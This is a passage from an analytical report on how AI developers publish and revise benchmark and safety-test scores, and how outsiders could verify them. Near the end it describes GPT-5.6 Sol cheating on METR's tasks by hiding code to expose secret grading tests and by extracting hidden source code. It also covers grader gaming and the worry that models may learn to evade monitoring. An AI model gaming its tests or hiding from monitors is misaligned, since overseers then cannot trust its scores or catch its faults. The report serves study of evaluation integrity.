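The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ExploitBench tests hacking skills.

OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the test run. It said it had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. It said the higher ExploitBench figure for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure. OpenAI first blamed the post's disappearance on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason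 was unrelated to the scores.

Random variation could plausibly explain some of the changes. All the FrontierMath percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Astra's 97.6 per cent is 40 problems, and Fable 5.1's three scores are 36, 32 and 34. If OpenAI did use 41 problems, each was worth 2.4 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell and rose again by a single problem, and Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points was four problems. But Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's model, and according to Forlini such scores usually come from published leaderboards, not OpenAI's own tests. If these scores did too, variation between OpenAI's checkpoints and test runs can't explain the change. OpenAI may have switched to a different source or setting for the model.

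The hallucination rates look even less like random variation. Both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their original values. That would be unlikely if OpenAI had run new measurements each time. It more likely had two sets of results, from two versions of the test or its grader, and switched to the second and back. The choice also affected how the models compared. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the first version and about a fifth as often in the second.

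A reader can't even work out how large a change to expect by chance. Anka Reuel, a lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. If the rates of 4.2 and 2 per cent came from two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, and chance could easily explain the change. With 5,000 questions in each set, the standard error would be about 0.35 points, making chance a very unlikely explanation.

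Reuel and Hardy suspect that "benchmaxxing", or running a test again under different conditions to get a higher score, may have played a part. OpenAI says in a disclaimer in its post that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Reporting the maximum inflates scores in the same way as choosing the best of several checkpoints. Astra's coding score also rose after the first version, from 57.7 to 57.9 per cent, a change too small to matter to customers.

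Some of the changes did not favor Astra, though. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks, the scores of two Anthropic models rose by 1 to 2 points. The higher ExploitBench figure for GPT-5.6 Sol made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. The changes look more like the result of a rushed launch than a consistent effort to make one model look better, although a rushed process would also leave plenty of room to choose whichever of two defensible numbers looked better.

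The draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6 per cent, and the live post raised it to 99.99. The choice of harness affected the score far more, since Astra scored only 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint and test settings are still changing. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. A dated note with the old figure, the new figure and the reason would have cleared up most of the confusion about Astra. Without the archived copies, outsiders would probably never have known about the change.

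### A detailed report can describe a bad test

Audits of published reports measure what a company discloses, which may have little to do with how good its internal work is. For example, OpenAI internally sets "indicative thresholds", results that would suggest a model has become dangerous. The o3 report didn't use them to show what would have changed its conclusion, so it failed that criterion in the comparison with STREAM, just as it would have if OpenAI had set no thresholds.

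The error can also go in the other direction. A developer that tested a model on 33 questions, with several wrong answers in the key, would do well in an audit if it published the number of questions, the grading method, the settings and the error bars. A rival with ten times as many carefully checked questions would do badly if it published only the final score. STREAM does assess whether a report describes quality control, but a description doesn't prove that the checks worked.

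Developers may also privately give government testing institutes details that an audit of public documents would miss. STREAM partly allows for this by letting a criterion count as met if a developer withholds a detail because it is sensitive and a third party vouches for the work. *Evaluation Cards* avoids the problem by marking what is missing without giving grades.

A low score in such an audit is therefore a reason to ask for more information, not evidence that the tests were poor. But a company that wants credit for good internal work has to let someone see it, and until recently it could choose who.

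### What the law requires, and who sees it

The law now requires developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about their tests, though the public gets much less of it than regulators do.

| Rule | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, but no test results | Test methods and results, on request | Not required |
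| EU code of practice | A summary of the safety report, where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | A full safety report with methods, results and samples | Normally required for the riskiest models |
| California's SB 53 | The company's safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Not required, but the company must disclose how far it used them |

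The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring an internal scorecard. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, on request. For the most powerful models, Annex XI requires the documents to include the evaluation criteria and metrics as well as the results. The AI Office could therefore learn how a developer judges its scores, which announcements and typical system cards don't reveal.

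The code of practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that follow its safety and security chapter give the AI Office a report on each of the riskiest models, with at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. None of the three published reports that Reed and colleagues examined included an example question. The code requires a developer to publish a summary of its report only if that would help to assess or reduce the risk, and the summary can leave out commercially sensitive material.

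SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information than the European rules do. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set and assess their thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't require them to publish the test questions, settings or number of attempts, so a company could comply and still fail most of the STREAM criteria. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

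The law would have required OpenAI to disclose little about GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers must publish a report when they make a model available to others, and OpenAI held this one back. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, but these cover only catastrophic risks. The law defines those as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model that gives users inaccurate accounts of its coding work may be unfit for release without posing a risk of that scale.

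New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The public will still depend largely on the developers' own accounts of their tests.

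The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on paper, because it includes an external auditor as well as internal controls and a board committee. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that broke its promise by giving its auditor only a summary would not be breaking the law.

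## Why developers withhold their criteria, and how a withheld test could be checked

Disclosure laws let developers keep trade secrets and security-sensitive details out of public view, and developers and their defenders give several reasons for doing so. Each reason, if sound, could justify withholding only some of the five things a developer can disclose, as the table shows.

| Reason for secrecy | Result | Test questions | Test conditions | Combining rule | Pass mark |
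|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions leak into training data | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff tune the model to the pass mark | No | No | No | From the training team | From the training team |
| Rivals learn where the company stands | Yes, for a time | No | No | No | No |
| Rivals learn how to go faster | Only a breakdown by cause | If they copy real research | Unpublished tools and methods | No | No |
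| Tests contain dangerous knowledge | Fine detail only | Yes | Prompts that get round refusals | No | No |
| The company is selling shares | Yes, for a time | No | No | No | No |

The worry about tuning to the test is the only reason to withhold the pass mark or the rule for combining scores, but a critic may need both to contest a verdict.

### Leaked questions and known pass marks

People copy published test questions onto websites and discuss the answers, and developers later collect those pages as training data. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of the tasks in a 400-task test and has also memorised the answers to 40 of them. It gets those 40 right, plus about 252 of the other 360, so it scores 73 per cent. The extra three points could easily be mistaken for progress. A developer can search its training data for exact copies of the questions, but paraphrases and translations are harder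 to find.

The data company Scale AI made this argument in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), which announced a set of public rankings. The company keeps the questions unpublished so that nobody can train on them, but it publishes details of how it runs the tests. The argument justifies withholding little more than the questions, because a model can't learn any answers from the fact that a test has 400 tasks, allows one attempt at each and has a pass mark of 80 per cent. A developer can also publish the questions once it stops using the test.

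Keeping the test questions from the public also does not prevent them from leaking into the training data inside the company. When a developer writes its own test, outsiders have to trust that it kept the questions out of the training data it assembled.

Staff who know a pass mark may aim for it instead of the behaviour it stands for. If the limit for rule-breaking is 17 per cent, a team might adjust the model until it reaches 16.9 and then stop. Likewise, a team that knows the company averages two scores can make up for a poor honesty score by improving how well the model follows instructions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, says in an endorsement of Scale's rankings that "companies are incentivized to game leaderboards", and a pass mark for release creates much the same incentive.

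A developer already knows its own pass mark, so hiding it from the public prevents tuning only if the company also hides it from the people who train the model. A company that doesn't do this can't use tuning as an excuse for secrecy. Even a team that knows the mark knows only when to stop, not how to reach it, if it hasn't seen the questions. Publishing the mark also makes tuning easier to spot. Outsiders who know the limit is 17 per cent have reason to ask whether a developer tuned to it if three models in a row score 16.8, 16.9 and 16.7, scores that would otherwise look unremarkable.

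### What rivals could learn

Companies normally treat pretraining figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, Pachocki acknowledged that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A company that discovers it is behind might spend more or change its methods. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

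The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin thinks Anthropic should now do the same. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he says he has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains the company's loss figures. He argues that OpenAI's disclosure shows such figures "can't be that commercially sensitive", and that the public interest in them clearly outweighs any harm to the company. His suspicion is plausible, because the summary of METR's data reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes historical data on the overall strength of Anthropic's models in pretraining.

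Calvin's argument is good but slightly overstated. OpenAI's decision shows that one company thought publishing was worth the disadvantages, but those disadvantages could be greater for other companies. OpenAI's curve ends in a steep improvement, so publishing it was also good publicity. A company whose curve had flattened would be giving its rivals and investors much worse news.

Because OpenAI measured its models' losses on private code, no rival except Microsoft could place its own models on the same scale. Rivals could see how fast OpenAI was improving, but not how far ahead or behind they were. Anthropic could protect itself in the same way by publishing a curve measured on its own private text. A common test would be more useful to the public, but rivals would also learn more from it.

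Information about a company's position goes out of date quickly. GPT-4's loss of 0.91, for example, can hardly help a competitor now. A developer could therefore publish its results six months late with little commercial harm. Results that late would be enough for people studying the pace of progress, but no use to anyone who needs to know about a dangerous ability before the model comes out.

Rivals learn very little from a pass mark alone, because it doesn't show how close the developer's models are to it. They may learn more from what the developer does next. If it has promised to pause at a loss of 0.70 and then announces a pause, everyone knows its models have reached roughly that loss. But a promise to pause is worth little if nobody can tell whether the developer has kept it.

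### A roadmap for others

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a different reason for withholding information when he defended the company's cuts to METR's report. He wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR was worried about AI development accelerating, so in his view a fuller report would have made that danger worse. Chan and Huamani report that he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives much the same explanation for the cuts.

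The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strong for the causes of progress. If a report revealed that one way of using AI to run experiments had produced a third of a company's gains, every competitor would know what to try next. The argument is also strong for test conditions that include unpublished tools, and for test questions that Anthropic has copied from its own research projects. It is much weaker for overall results. Competitors can't learn a method from an estimate that Anthropic is improving twice as fast as before, and Anthropic let METR publish that estimate.

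This argument is also hard to check, because safety and commercial reasons can justify the same cuts. A company could black out a paragraph because it would help rivals or because it was embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell which. Anthropic could partly address this by letting the reviewer label each cut with its reason, such as "training method" or "staff matter", and say whether it agreed.

### Dangerous knowledge

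Secrecy is easiest to defend for tests about weapons. The answer key to a test on growing a dangerous pathogen would contain part of the instructions for growing one. The questions alone could help an attacker by showing which steps experts find difficult, and the prompts that testers use to get a model past its refusals could help too. A developer might also have to publish only rough results, since a detailed breakdown by topic could show an attacker which model to use for each task.

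None of these reasons for withholding applies to the number of questions, the way the developer grades answers, the scores of human experts or the score that would trigger new safeguards. A developer can also show what the questions are like without revealing sensitive information. For the 33-question benchmark on biological weapons, Anthropic could have published a similar question about brewer's yeast.

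### Does the stock market listing explain Anthropic's silence?

thezvi's suggestion that securities law may be keeping Anthropic from publishing its losses rests on two claims. The first concerns the "quiet period" around its listing, which he says lasts until 14 December 2026. The second concerns Section 11 of the Securities Act, under which investors can sue over errors and omissions in a company's registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public.

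He has the date right. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the quiet period continues until 25 days after the offering. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, so the quiet period ends on 14 December.

A company can still make some public statements during the quiet period. The period is based on Section 5 of the Act, which still governs when a company may offer and sell its shares (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). Regulators and courts interpret "offer" very broadly. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's explainer *Quiet Period*, the word can cover any communication that might generate public interest in the company. The Commission has therefore made exceptions, including one for factual business information.

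Gibson Dunn sets out the conditions for that exception, known as Rule 169:

- The information must be about the past, not the future.
- The company must have regularly released the same type of information before.
- The timing, manner and form must be consistent with those earlier releases.
- The intended audience must be people such as customers and suppliers, not investors.
- The information must come from the employees who have normally released it.

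A system card for a new model should fit these conditions fairly well, because Anthropic has published many of them. A chart of pretraining losses would probably fail the second condition, because the company has no record of publishing such figures. That wouldn't make the chart illegal, since Rule 169 is only one way to comply with the law. But Anthropic would have to argue that a chart of its rapid progress, published while investors were deciding whether to buy its shares, wasn't a way of attracting them. A forecast of future losses would be even riskier. Gibson Dunn advises companies to avoid even a sentence like "We expect to continue to grow".

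One possible penalty is letting buyers return their shares for a refund. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, about $79 billion in total, so its lawyers have reason to worry about even a small chance of that penalty.

Section 11 is a poorer explanation for a delay of a few weeks. thezvi imagines an investor asking why, if Anthropic had the loss figures, it left them out of the registration statement. An omission is a problem under Section 11 only if the fact was material and the law required the company to include it, or if leaving it out made other statements misleading. Investors can bring such a claim up to three years after the offering, so if this risk stopped Anthropic from publishing its losses in November, it will still exist after 14 December.

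Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that securities law left it some freedom to discuss its research publicly. The company filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Three days after the amendment, METR published its report, and McCandlish wrote at length on X about the pace of Anthropic's research. He didn't mention securities law among his reasons for the cuts to METR's report.

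The listing also can't explain Anthropic's silence in earlier years, because the company made its first confidential submission to the Commission only on 1 June 2026. Microsoft's disclosure doesn't settle the matter, because Microsoft has been on the stock market for decades and wasn't in the middle of a first share sale. The law gives Anthropic a believable reason to hold back new results until mid-December, but not a good reason to withhold a safety test's pass mark, which doesn't describe the company's prospects.

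### Private questions and public promises

Some secrecy is justified, particularly for test questions. Outsiders can still check a good deal if the developer publishes everything else about the test, including how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, how many there are, how the model takes the test and how the grader works.

Scale's rankings are an example of this approach. To test a model over the internet, Scale has to send it the questions, which the model's developer can then find in its own logs. So by default, Scale accepts a model only if its developer has never had a model tested on those questions. It sometimes makes an exception for a major launch, but greys out the result and notes the risk. In practice, a set of questions lasts about one round of testing per developer, after which Scale has to pay experts to write more.

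Readers also have to take Scale's word for the quality of the questions. Scale said it planned to have outside organisations help review its work. That would be worthwhile, especially because Scale sells AI developers a product for testing and improving their models.

A developer could have a withheld test's quality checked with little effort by letting an outside expert read a random sample of the questions. For example, after publishing a score on a 400-question test, the developer could let the expert draw 40 questions at random. If a tenth of the test's official answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is only about 1 per cent. The developer would then replace those 40 questions and keep the other 360 secret. The check takes some of the expert's time and relies on the expert being able to recognise a wrong answer. It can easily miss a problem that affects only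 two or three questions.

The developer can also publish its pass mark before it has a score. It might announce that it will test the last checkpoint of the training run once, and release the model only if it breaks a rule in at most 17 per cent of tasks. If the model then scores 18 per cent, the developer can't claim that the pass mark was always 20. Publishing pass marks in advance would have shown whether OpenAI changed them between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

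This requires almost nothing of the developer except giving up some flexibility. If the developer finds that the test is faulty, it can still change the limit, as long as it publishes the change with a date and a reason. The date has to come before the checkpoint exists, because otherwise the developer could run the test privately and then present a limit just above the score as a prediction. Even a limit fixed in advance can be far too lenient.

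### Sealing a test with a hash

A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a secret test by publishing a hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

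To seal a test, the developer would do the following:

1. It puts the questions, answer key, scoring code, test conditions, combining rule and pass mark into one file.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, for a reason explained below.
3. It runs SHA-256 on the file and publishes the 64 characters, with the date, somewhere it can't alter them later.
4. It trains the model, runs the test and publishes the score.
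5. It shows the file to an auditor, or publishes it once the test is out of use.
6. The auditor runs SHA-256 on the file. If the 64 characters match the published ones, this is the file that the developer sealed.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only a pass mark in whole percentages, there would be 101 possibilities, from 0 to 100. Anyone could hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matched. Adding a 256-bit random number creates about 10^77 possibilities for each pass mark.

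A sealed file can also keep the training team from tuning a model to the pass mark. A review board can choose the mark, publish its hash and withhold the number from the team until the model has been scored. Outsiders also have to wait to see the mark, but they can then use the hash to check that the board didn't change it.

The hash can also be combined with the random sample. The developer hashes each question separately, with its own random number, and publishes all 400 hashes. If the expert draws question 217, the developer reveals that question and its random number, and the expert checks them against the 217th hash. The developer can't substitute a better question for the inspection, and the questions that aren't drawn stay hidden.

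All this takes a few seconds of computing and some careful record-keeping. Correcting even a typo changes the hash, so a developer that finds a mistake in its answer key has to seal a second version and keep the first for the auditor to compare.

A dishonest developer could publish hashes of five versions of the file, each with a different pass mark, and later reveal only the version that suits it. To prevent this, developers would need to number their hashes in a public register and reveal the file behind every one.

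A matching hash shows that the file existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the test was any good, that the model hadn't trained on the questions, or that the published score came from this test.

The developer can at least identify which model it tested by publishing a hash of the checkpoint. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hashing it at a gigabyte per second would take about an hour and a half. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that a checkpoint was the same one, but would still have to run the test to confirm the score.

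### Letting someone else run the test

The simplest way to confirm a score is for an outside organisation to hold the questions and run the test. The developer then has much less opportunity to train on the questions or adjust the grader. A developer will sometimes share private test material, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, although Microsoft scored only its own model.

For the most sensitive tests, the developer doesn't want its model on someone else's computers, and the tester doesn't want its questions in the developer's logs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and the environment outputs the score.

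The processor then signs a statement of what it ran, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which adapts the idea to funding applications, outsiders can verify that a specific model took the test under specific conditions and that nobody modified the results.

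The method uses existing hardware. *Attestable Audits* cites a 2023 article on using Nvidia's H100 processors for this kind of confidential computing. But a large model runs on many processors at once, and all of them and the connections between them would need the same protection.

Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. It cites BadRAM, an attack that tampers with a computer's memory to break into such environments. This is a particular concern when the developer owns the machine, because the developer then has physical access and a motive. The developer and the tester would do better to use a computer that neither of them owns.

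### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant could prove that they qualify without disclosing their income.

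A developer would prove a statement about its model instead. Let w be the model's parameters and q the test questions with their answers. The developer publishes the hash of each, H(w) and H(q), along with the scoring program and a score of 80 per cent. It then proves that it knows some w and q for which

hash(w) = H(w), hash(q) = H(q) and score(w, q) = 0.80

To do this, the developer's software turns the whole calculation into a very long list of simple equations. The proof shows that the developer has values that satisfy all the equations, without revealing those values. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the model or the questions, or rerunning the test.

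*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind and demonstrates it on a range of real models. (A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) The system keeps the model's parameters secret but makes the test inputs public, so it suits a developer that wants to protect its model and doesn't mind publishing the test. To hide the test inputs as well, a developer would have to include them in the secret part of the proof, as in the formula above.

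Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes this computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and the method as a medium- to long-term prospect. MAI-2 Base uses 80 billion parameters for each token, so a proof for 400 tasks with 10,000 generated tokens each would have to cover roughly 3 × 10^17 multiplications.

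Even if a proof were free to produce, it would leave some gaps. Because scores vary from run to run, a developer could run the test 20 times and prove only the best result. Cryptographers usually prevent this by taking the test's random numbers from a public source, such as a lottery draw, after the developer has published its hashes. A proof also covers only what happens inside the calculation. If a person grades the answers, or the model looks things up on live websites, the developer would have to supply the grades or web pages itself, and the proof couldn't show that they were genuine.

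A proof of the score also wouldn't show that the model had never seen the questions. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists several papers on proofs of training, which are meant to show that a developer produced a model by a stated process from stated data. In principle, a developer could combine such a proof with another showing that the data didn't contain the test. But training a frontier model takes far more computation than testing it, so this is even further from being practical than proving the score.

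Cryptography can't fix a flawed test question. For example, a developer could prove that its model gave the official answer to the oganesson question in Humanity's Last Exam, but someone who knows chemistry would still have to read the question to notice that the answer was wrong.

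## What outside testers find when they run the models themselves

Outsiders can check a score on a public benchmark without cryptography. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can pay to use it, ask it the same questions and compare the results.

### Repeating a public benchmark

Epoch AI tested models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science questions, and compared its results with the developers' scores. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is undated but includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

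| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
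| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error and looked for results beyond 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. No model came close, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

The test could only have caught large exaggerations, though. For the difference to count as significant, Meta would have had to claim about 72.5 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.5 points more than Epoch measured. The standard errors also seem to include random variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though Epoch and the developers used the same questions. If the errors were the right size for this comparison, about a third of the differences should have exceeded one standard error, but none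 did.

Six of the seven developers' self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a small bias, which would hardly matter to a customer but could change the order of two closely matched models.

A sound score on one benchmark also doesn't show that a developer's other scores are sound. According to The Next Web, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results. Epoch's check of a single benchmark could not have settled that dispute.

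Newer comparisons are less consistent. *Evaluation Cards* found that organisations often disagreed by more than 5 per cent about the same model and measure. For GPT-6 Astra, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate on its own knowledge benchmark had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent, while OpenAI's internal test showed a fall from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. Both tests show that Astra makes things up less often, but the rates they give for it are 47 percentage points apart.

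### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

An outside tester can even get two very different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. The foundation that runs the benchmark tested Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

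| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, costing about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

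The harnesses differ in what they carry over from earlier turns. Suppose that on turn 50 Astra works out that pressing one tile rotates another. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra keeps, so if Astra doesn't write this rule down, it may have to work it out again later. The Provider Adapter passes Astra's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long histories to make them fit.

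Both scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are correct. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it suits a comparison between Astra and a rival. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. These are ordinary features of OpenAI's service that any software developer can use, as The Next Web points out, so the higher score is more relevant to a customer, or to someone worried about what a skilled user could do with the model.

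The scores mislead only when someone compares results from the two different setups. Many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". The quotation leaves out that this result came from the Provider Adapter.

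ARC Prize's table probably also explains why OpenAI's figure changed at launch. The 98.6 per cent in the draft for journalists matches the table's result at maximum effort, and the 99.99 per cent in the live post is close to its 99.9 at high effort. OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six results, which averaged 98.3. This inflated the score very little, because all six were close to 100.

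The choice of harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Other companies' models are also sensitive to the harness. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, according to The Next Web.

### METR and the model that cheated

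In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than a paying customer gets. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to its Codex harness and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used this access to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

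The same set of runs produced three very different estimates, depending on what METR did with the cheating:

| How METR counts an attempt that cheats | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for counting cheating has a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. As a simplified example, suppose METR has 20 tasks that each take a person about 16 hours, and the model solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If METR excludes the eight tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is six out of 12, or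 50 per cent, and the horizon is about 16 hours.

The real estimates vary much more widely because METR had no tasks lasting weeks. When a model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend its curve past the data to estimate the task length at which success would fall to 50 per cent. Small changes in the curve can then change that estimate a lot. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

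All three rules have drawbacks. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Discarding it biases the sample if the model cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. The normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to trust the model with a job, since an answer obtained by cheating is no use to them. But when judging danger, it is risky to assume that the model couldn't have done the work.

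METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly independent of OpenAI's internal scorecard, so citing it to confirm OpenAI's scores partly counts the same evidence twice.

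METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

METR drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This is reasonable for a model as clumsy as GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model better at scheming might leave less evidence. METR accepts that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.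 It believes an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because doing so takes deep access to the company's systems.

### How often cheating spoils a score

Other testers have tried to measure how much cheating affects ordinary benchmark scores. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published a review of the records of its own tests of AI agents. CAISI found two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, in which a model gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

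CAISI used language models to review the test transcripts for cheating. It gave these reviewer models each task's intended solution, which made them better at recognising an unintended one. Each reviewer model rated its confidence, from 1 to 10, that the tested model had cheated, and CAISI reported the cases where the average rating was at least 5.

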